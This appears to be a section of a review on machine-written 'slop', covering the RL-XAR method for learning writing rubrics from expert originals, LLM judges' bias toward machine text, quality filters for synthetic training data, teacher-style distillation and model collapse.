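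Experts and general readers sometimes agree. When researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups tended to prefer its imitations of that author to those by trained writers. The estimated chance of preferring the model's writing was 58% for experts and 70% for general readers. The training had removed many of the clichés that experts disliked, and general readers liked the result even more than before. But clichés can't have been the whole problem, because in the prompted passages, they and similar features of style explained only about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was as AI and how much experts disliked it.

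## Learning rubrics from expert originals

Expert edits are expensive, but huge amounts of finished expert writing exist. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta's research laboratory FAIR use this writing to learn rubrics that score expert writing above a model's, and then train the model with those rubrics. They call the method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, or RL-XAR.

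Developers already used rubrics as training rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied them to tasks with no single right answer. A language model often supplies the criteria. For *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples by a larger one. If the larger model's criteria for good writing are poor, the small model will probably learn them too. Li and colleagues instead assume that the expert's text is better and change the rubric until it scores that text higher.

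### Judges that prefer the replacement

Li and colleagues first tested whether existing judges recognise expert writing. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. The judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

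Rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, the replacement scored higher every time.

The test was probably small. The two percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, the number of sections in the 13 papers the researchers set aside for developing and testing rubrics. If the test used those 52 sections, chance could explain the lower figure, but not the higher one or the rubric result.

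This is a failure only if the originals really are better, and Li and colleagues didn't ask outside readers whether they were. The best evidence that experts and LLM judges differ in this way comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 105 researchers compared anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. Machine-written reviews won only 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human ones (23.0%). An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human reviews eighth out of ten, with a rating of 310 compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews.

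The judge ranked the nine machine systems in almost the same order as the experts did. Recalculating from the published ratings gives a rank correlation of 0.97 without the human reviews and 0.64 with them, though the paper reports 0.47 for all ten. The judge could therefore tell a good machine review from a poor one, and its large error was in rating the human ones. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) fits this pattern. When an LLM judge compared two machine-written research reports, it agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. That comparison covered only ten pairs.

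LLM judges don't always favour machine text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models all rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, and only partly preferred model summaries for coherence and conciseness.

Readers don't always prefer the original, either. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists in language technology to rate passages from papers and versions polished by GPT-3.5. Overall, the specialists found the polished versions clearer and more exciting. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers with a background in machine learning to choose among an original abstract, a model's edit of it, and one the model wrote from the paper. Readers who didn't know which was which had no significant preference. A rule that always ranks the original first will therefore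 sometimes be wrong, even for scientific prose.

### Rewriting the instructions for the rubric

RL-XAR doesn't use one fixed rubric. It uses a *meta-prompt*, a set of instructions from which a language model writes a rubric for each missing section. The method works as follows:

1. The current model writes replacements for sections by experts.
2. A language model follows the meta-prompt to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria for each section.
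3. A judge scores the original and the replacement from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
4. Another model, the optimizer, sees the average scores and short notes on each training example, starting with those where the original did worst. It rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap in the original's favour.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the researchers keep the best meta-prompt and train the writer against its rubrics.
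6. They return to step 1 with the trained writer, and stop when the optimizer can no longer find a gap.

The total score for a section is:

score = (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ) × length factor

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and sᵢ is its score. The length factor is 1 if the section's word count is between 88% and 115% of the original's, and falls to 0 over the next 20 percentage points in either direction. Without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it.

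In the first trial, the optimizer worked with eight papers, and the researchers checked each new meta-prompt on five others. Kimi K2.6 was the optimizer, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the replacements and the rubrics and also served as the judge. On the five other papers, the gap (the original's average score minus the replacement's) began at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth.

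Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's replacements, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The experts' originals rose only from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10. These averages give a final gap of 2.3, so they may come from a different round than the peak. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the same meta-prompt gave a smaller gap of +1.65.

### What the learned rubrics reward

The first rubrics were checklists of a paper's claims, methods and results. A section scored well if it mentioned many of them, so the model did best by summarizing the whole paper, and the expert lost marks for deliberately leaving things out. The later rubrics reward sections that are selective, concise and limited to their purpose.

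This can reverse a result. Suppose a paper presents a translation program for cheap phones. The original conclusion explains what the authors learned about trading accuracy for speed. The replacement describes the program's design again and lists its scores in six languages.

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Covers the method | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
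| First | Covers the results | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
| First | Relates to earlier work | 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| First | Clear writing | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| | **Total** | | **4.6** | **8.6** |
| Learned | Stays within the section's job | 0.4 | 9 | 2 |
| Learned | Selects what matters | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Learned | Concise | 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Learned | Precise where it should be | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| | **Total** | | **8.2** | **3.8** |

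The criteria and weights in the lower half follow the meta-prompt from the fifth round. Under that meta-prompt, a section that dumps results belonging elsewhere can score at most 2 out of 10 on the most important criterion. The meta-prompt also includes the principle "Omission Is a Virtue" and an instruction for the rubric writer to prefer a slightly generic passage that keeps to its purpose over a detailed one that doesn't.

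These rules are much stricter than good practice, though some of the advice is good. A conclusion that repeats the methods section, for example, is a common kind of padding. But the meta-prompt also forbids exact results in an abstract, while the Association for Computing Machinery's guidelines say an abstract should sometimes be able to serve as "a substitute for reading the paper itself". Missing numbers were also a frequent complaint about the human-written abstracts in Akpinar and colleagues' study. A model trained on this rule would learn to leave out exact results that many readers want.

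The meta-prompt also forbids related-work sections from mentioning the paper's own method. Li and colleagues break this rule in every paragraph of their own related-work section, because readers want to know how the new method differs from the old ones.

### Three rubrics for one writer

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. The model wrote 16 versions of each section, a larger Qwen model scored them against the learned rubric, and training made the better versions more likely. The researchers trained the writer twice, learning a new rubric before each round, and then learned a third rubric only for testing. (Each "rubric" here is really a meta-prompt that produces a rubric for every section.)

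GPT-5.6 judged the final test. The scale sets the expert original at 10, so a score above 10 means the model's section did better than the expert's. A writer's overall score is its lowest on the three rubrics.

| Writer | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert original | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
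| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

"Untrained" here means without RL-XAR. Training raised the model's overall score from 8.1 to 9.6, the highest in the test. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the first rubric, which the researchers had used for training. The two models tie on the third rubric, which the researchers hadn't used for training.

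The third rubric also gives the fairest estimate of what training achieved, an improvement from 8.4 to 9.6. It may understate the improvement, because Li and colleagues designed this rubric to expose the faults the trained model still had.

The row for one round of training shows the risk of testing a model with the rubric used to train it. The model scored 11.0 on the first rubric, higher than the experts, but its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0, which left its overall score lower than before training. The revised scientific papers similarly got worse as their slop scores fell, but here a second rubric measured the decline.

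The researchers also applied RL-XAR to fiction and Wikipedia, with one round of training each. For fiction, the model continued novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the next best model, Claude Opus 5. But this test used the same learned rubric as the training and changed only the judge. The 8.2 is therefore comparable to the paper-writing model's 11.0 after one round, and the researchers did not use a second story rubric to check whether something else had got worse.

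On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak. A lack of knowledge may be just as important, because the model had to write about an obscure subject from little more than the article's title and a section heading. Training in selection and economy wouldn't teach it the missing facts. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored only 2.9.

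### Origin, quality, or one model's faults

The optimizer looks for criteria on which human text scores higher than model text, and it can use any consistent difference between them, whether or not that difference affects quality. Li and colleagues compare their method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and a second learns to tell them from real examples without learning to judge their quality.

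They took several precautions:

- They told the optimizer to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
- The optimizer never saw the sections themselves, only scores, the names of the criteria and the judge's brief reasons. This makes it harder to pick up small habits of wording.
- The length factor prevents a rubric from simply favouring shorter or longer text.
- They checked the rubrics on papers that the optimizer hadn't worked with, and with judges from other companies.
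- For fiction and Wikipedia, they dropped passages that a model could recite from memory.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the rubric detected only human origin, in which case it should favour well-written and badly written human papers equally. They sorted papers by writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6. The gap was +1.39 for the best-written papers, +0.95 for the middle group and +0.37 for the worst.

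This is decent evidence that the rubrics measure more than origin, but the researchers measured the papers' quality with a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, which rated conciseness, structure and six other features. The test may therefore show only that two sets of criteria applied by language models overlap. The team also used these ratings to choose its examples of expert writing when it developed the rubrics, taking the 13 highest-rated papers of 400. RL-XAR was developed because language models seem to misjudge expert writing, yet it relied on one to choose the expert scientific papers. The fiction and Wikipedia tests avoid this problem because prize juries and Wikipedia's reviewers chose the expert texts.

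Eight of the ten models in the full test scored higher on the second rubric than the expert originals did, and GPT-5.6 scored highest, with 11.5. Neither a good measure of expert quality nor a good detector of human origin should produce that result. It probably arose because Li and colleagues learned the rubric by comparing experts with their own half-trained model, which had picked up unusual faults from its first round of training. The rubric penalised those faults, so models without them scored very well. A learned rubric may therefore describe the faults of one particular model at one stage of its training.

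That can still be useful for training. If a developer keeps finding and correcting the current model's faults, its writing may improve even though no single rubric defines good writing. The method could still work if the rubrics only learned to identify a text's origin, because a model whose text was indistinguishable from an expert's in every respect would write as well as the expert. But it would not write better, so the method gives no clear route to the "superhuman" writing the researchers hope for. The method also fails if the rubrics miss some of the differences between the model's text and the expert's.

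The stories show that the rubrics do miss some. The researchers measured features of style in the model's continuations and the authors' own:

| Feature | Authors | Untrained | Trained | Trained with a style check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

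After training, the model's sentences were 59% longer than the authors', and it used more semicolons than they did. It had overshot the literary style it was supposed to match, and the rubric score gave no sign of this. The last column shows a partial remedy, in which a program multiplies the rubric score by the average of 12 style scores:

reward = rubric score × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂) / 12

Each s is 1 if the feature is within one standard deviation of the author's value, and falls steadily as the difference grows from one to four standard deviations. This brought the sentences and semicolons most of the way back without changing the rubric score. The program compares every passage with the author's own, so it rewards resemblance rather than quality.

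A safer way to correct a judge is to let experts say which text is better. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge past comparisons on similar topics or with a similar structure, along with research gaps identified in expert-written reviews. The judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79. In those comparisons, the experts sometimes preferred the machine's review. RL-XAR's training data contains no such cases, because it always labels the original as better. If experts would prefer the model's version of a paper section as often as they preferred machine-written reviews, nearly a quarter of the pairs would train the rubric to score the worse version higher. Expert votes cost money, though, and much of RL-XAR's appeal is that it avoids that cost.

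### The claim to have solved slop

On 29 September 2026, a month before the paper came out, Jason Weston, one of its senior authors, announced the work on X: "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) compared this claim with the human evidence, which consisted of 38 judgments.

Li and colleagues judged all 38 comparisons between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.5-27B themselves, without knowing which version had written which section. They preferred the trained version in 16 of 18 comparisons for scientific papers and 19 of 20 for stories. Guessing would almost never produce such one-sided results, so the trained model's writing clearly differed in ways the researchers liked.

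The judges' preferences may not be typical. They used their own papers for the scientific sections, which made them experts on the content, but they may have favoured whatever was closest to their original text. They disliked the untrained model's sections for being miniature papers full of unnecessary numbers, faults that their rubrics penalise. Blinding doesn't help much if the judges already prefer what the rubric rewards. It may also not have worked fully for the stories, since one version's sentences were on average twice as long as the other's.

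The judgments also support a narrower claim than Weston's, which is that the developers of a mid-sized model thought training had improved it. Nobody compared the trained model's sections with the expert originals or with those of a leading model such as Claude Opus 5.5, and no outside reader took part. The paper is more cautious than the post and describes both human studies as small and preliminary. It also acknowledges that the rubrics may be biased towards the trained model and don't yet fully capture expert quality.

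## Filtering slop out of synthetic training data

Reward models and rubrics change a model's writing by scoring its output. Developers can also change it earlier by choosing the model's training text. That choice matters more as models generate more of this text, because a model trained on another model's output can reproduce its writing patterns.

### Where generated text enters training

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly web pages. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions from a much smaller set of examples and preferences. Generated text can enter in four ways:

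- **Ordinary web pages.** A crawl of the web picks up whatever people publish, including unlabelled chatbot output.
- **Rephrased web pages.** Developers discard much of the web text they collect, and *RePro* (2025) describes good human text as scarce. Some therefore have a model rewrite pages, for example as clear prose or as questions and answers.
- **Synthetic textbooks.** A model writes new chapters about topics taken from the web.
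- **Instruction examples.** A stronger model, the *teacher*, answers prompts, and a *student* model learns to reproduce the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it crucial to filter the teacher's responses.

### How a quality filter works

Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers usually build a filter in four steps:

1. A language model scores a sample of documents. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, Llama 3 70B scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
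2. A much smaller model, the classifier, learns to predict those scores.
3. The classifier scores every document, and the developers set a threshold, often 3.
4. Documents that pass go into the training data. Some developers also rescue near misses. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German language model for phones, describes rephrasing documents that scored between 1.5 and 2.

Even a mediocre filter can change the mix considerably. Suppose 400,000 of a million documents are padded. A moderate filter catches 70% of the padded documents and rejects 20% of the useful ones. A strict filter catches 90% of the padded documents but rejects 50% of the useful ones.

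| Filter | Padded documents kept | Useful documents kept | Padded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 600,000 | 40% |
| Moderate | 120,000 | 480,000 | 20% |
| Strict | 40,000 | 300,000 | 12% |

In general, if a filter catches a share *c* of the padded documents and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the useful ones:

odds of padding after = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − w)

The moderate filter halves the padded share but also removes 120,000 useful documents. Running it again changes nothing, because every document that passed would pass again. The remaining padding consists of the padded documents that the classifier scored as good, so it is not a random sample.

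### Classifiers that reward style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether a document's presentation affects the scores three such classifiers give it. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Of the documents that had scored 2 or lower, between 5% and 7%, depending on the classifier, passed a threshold of 3 after the rewrite.

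Some of those higher scores may be justified, since a reorganised page can be easier to learn from. But the labels also seem too high. When master's students scored 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. Generated text often has the clean, orderly style that raises these scores, so such a filter may let bland machine text through.

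Another kind of filter needs no scores. Developers choose a trusted collection, such as answers to science questions, and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give a document this score:

score = p_trusted / (p_trusted + p_web)

Here p_trusted and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the two collections. Suppose news reports make up 10% of the trusted collection and 20% of the web, while worked maths problems make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. News reports then score 0.33 and maths problems 0.91, although the trusted collection contains ten times as many news reports. The filter therefore favours text for being rare on the web as well as for being common in the trusted collection.

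Models trained on more strictly filtered text generally answered more science questions correctly. But they often became worse at predicting the trusted collection itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing noise. Such a filter could remove spam and broken pages but be poor at ranking two competent articles, which a slop filter would need to do.

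### Two definitions of junk, tested by training

Another way to test a definition of junk is to train a model on text that fits the definition and measure what gets worse. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using about a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. The posts were written by people, but the same method could be applied to AI slop.

The researchers defined junk in two ways:

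- **By engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By content.** GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and high-quality posts, such as accurate or thoughtful ones.

For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the consensus of three researchers on 76% of a sample. If GPT-4o-mini gave each label to half the sample, as the description suggests, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 0.52. That is much higher than the copy-editors' agreement on slop, though the three researchers had discussed their differences before reaching a consensus.

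Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% junk. They then trained every model on the same 5,000 instruction examples. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on science questions, which it answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on tasks that require finding information in long texts.

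| Junk share | Science, junk by engagement | Science, junk by content | Long texts, junk by engagement | Long texts, junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Twitter posts | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

When junk was defined by engagement, the damage grew with the share of junk. A filter that cut that share from 50% to 20% would have restored performance on long texts to the level of the junk-free mixture. When junk was defined by content, most of the damage appeared only when the mixture was all junk, so even a filter that left 80% junk would have looked adequate on these two tests. Other models were less sensitive. With pure engagement junk, Qwen3 4B lost 3.9 points on the science questions and less than one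 point on long texts.

Junk defined by engagement had a larger effect than junk defined by content, but this doesn't prove that engagement is the better definition, because the engagement comparison was more extreme. It set short, viral posts against some of the longest and least popular ones, while the content comparison sorted all posts into two groups. An equally extreme selection by content might have done more damage.

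Length explains only part of the effect. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, training on junk gave science accuracy 10.0 points lower than training on the comparison posts. When they selected by popularity alone, the gap was 16.6 points. A filter that uses only the text can't measure popularity directly. Checks for repetitive vocabulary and exact duplicates, both common, would not have flagged the popular junk, because it had a slightly more varied vocabulary than the comparison posts and fewer exact duplicates (5.1% against 14.1%).

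The damage was hard to undo. Even with ten times as many instruction examples, the model trained on pure engagement junk still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions. It mostly failed by answering without reasoning, perhaps because the posts were so short. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth greatly reduced the damage, but the model also learned less from the posts.

Xing and colleagues tested reasoning, retrieval, safety and personality, but not the quality of the models' prose. A researcher could test a definition of padding in the same way by training one model on padded documents and another on concise versions of the same documents, then having readers compare the models' writing.

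### When filters remove useful text

Filtering also loses the information in the rejected documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1% of the tokens, and one that removed only repetitive documents kept 45.3%.

The smallest models predicted new text better after training on filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample after many passes through the data. At every level of computing power, at least two of the other datasets gave better results than the one made with the repetition filter. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

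Filters can still help at current levels of computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire web collection of 240 trillion tokens without filtering would become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, reports that its filters discard a little useful text but that the net effect "remains strongly positive".

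The study provides little evidence about slop, because its web text dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI writing. It also measured how well models predict text, not how well they write, and a model can learn to predict padding without producing more of it. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models can keep obvious junk separate from good text, and that the real danger is bad text that looks good, such as an ordinary page that gives the wrong capital of France. Bland machine text on a respectable-looking page may resemble that case more than scrambled words do.

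### Habits that students learn from teachers

Some of a teacher model's habits are easy to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counted stock phrases in 200 maths answers from each of several teachers. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, about seven per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. A filter can remove such phrases, and earlier research cited in the paper found that a carefully designed prompt can prevent some of them.

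Grammatical habits are harder to remove. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted sequences of three to five parts of speech, a method also used to find syntactic templates. They built a profile of each possible teacher and looked for one unusually close to the student.

The researchers tested the method on 12 public models. Each began as a student trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and other groups then trained it further, mostly by reinforcement learning. For all 12, the method picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher from ten candidates, on both maths and conversation. In another 13 training histories, the teacher's patterns appeared once the student had trained on its answers and were still detectable at every later stage they checked.

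A filter that only deletes stock phrases would therefore probably leave much of the teacher's style in place. But in some of the study's tests, further training on other examples made the teacher impossible to identify, so the patterns aren't permanent. The study doesn't show that readers dislike them.

Developers can instead avoid copying the teacher model's style. In the method from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the teacher supplies the tokens that carry the reasoning, and the student model supplies those that are mainly stylistic.

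### Models fine-tuned on human text

If slop came only from preference training or a machine teacher, fine-tuning a model on human text alone should remove it. In May 2026, the blogger Rosmine tested this idea in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*. Rosmine trained Qwen3 models to reproduce about 185,000 web documents from prompts and outlines, then compared their output with documents that they hadn't trained on. There were three main measures:

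- **Token distance** is the straight-line distance between two lists of token frequencies, √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)², where mᵢ and hᵢ are the frequencies of token *i* in the model's texts and the human ones.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the meanings of texts through their embeddings. Its square is the average similarity between two model texts, plus that between two human texts, minus twice that between a model text and a human text. If these averages are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.65, the result is 0.80 + 0.60 − 1.30 = 0.10. Identical distributions give 0.
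- **The judge score** is twice the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 mini prefers the model's text to the human one. A score of 1 means that it prefers each equally often.

Ordinary fine-tuning left a gap on all three. Rosmine then applied a new method, *Distribution Fine Tuning* (DFT), which is designed to make the outputs as a whole match the training texts instead of imitating one text at a time. The FTPO method of Paech and colleagues, by contrast, corrects only listed phrases. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning are the best results for each measure across many settings, while the DFT figures come from a single model with fixed settings.

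| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token distance | 0.0039 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Judge score | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1 |

The judge score is the least convincing measure. The same judge preferred GPT-5.4's texts to human ones in 98% of comparisons, so a higher score may not mean more human-like writing. DFT halved MMD, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

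Simple counts show part of the problem. One is the share of texts in which three sentences in a row begin with the same word. Another is the share that contain non-English characters, which often indicate that the output has gone wrong.

| Source | Three sentences with the same first word | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
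| Fine-tuned, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuned, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| DFT | 18.6% | 8.1% |

Low temperatures can cause repetition even without preference training, because they make a token with probability *p* more or less likely in proportion to p^(1/T), where *T* is the temperature. If three possible next words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 69%, 26% and 5%. Some developers accept the repetition to avoid errors, because at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model's occasional bad choices spoil many more texts.

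Rosmine started from Qwen3 models that had already learned to follow instructions, because the base versions followed the prompts badly, so earlier preference training may have caused some of the gap. Still, the effect of temperature and the loss of variety that Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured before preference training suggest that preference training isn't the only cause of slop.

The evidence for DFT as a remedy is weaker. The method is secret, Rosmine offers it as a service, and language models made all the quality judgments. DFT's texts also contained non-English characters far more often than human texts did.

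### Model collapse and the share of real text

Training each model on the previous one's output can cause *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that less common elements of the original data disappeared first and that the models eventually produced nonsense.

Chance alone can start model collapse. Suppose an expression occurs in one text in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the next model gets no example of the expression. Blander text could therefore be an early sign of collapse, well before the output becomes nonsense.

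*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) replied that collapse depends on replacing the old data. According to MINT Research's review, the paper showed that adding synthetic data to the real data avoids collapse. In the example above, the original texts with the rare expression would still be in every later model's training data.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later, less reassuring result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof concerns the limits of adding more data, so a much larger synthetic share can still help when the training set's size is fixed.

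Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Making synthetic textbooks one third of the mixture eventually helped, but making them two thirds gave worse results than web text alone. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that larger models tolerated about twice the share of synthetic data that smaller ones did.

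Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training on generated text, while the web can accumulate the output of many generations of models. If each round adds as much generated text as there was real text at the start, the real share falls to 10% after nine rounds, even if nothing is deleted. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. To maintain that share, developers need to know which documents people wrote. Web pages collected before ChatGPT's release are the safest source, but they contain nothing about later events.
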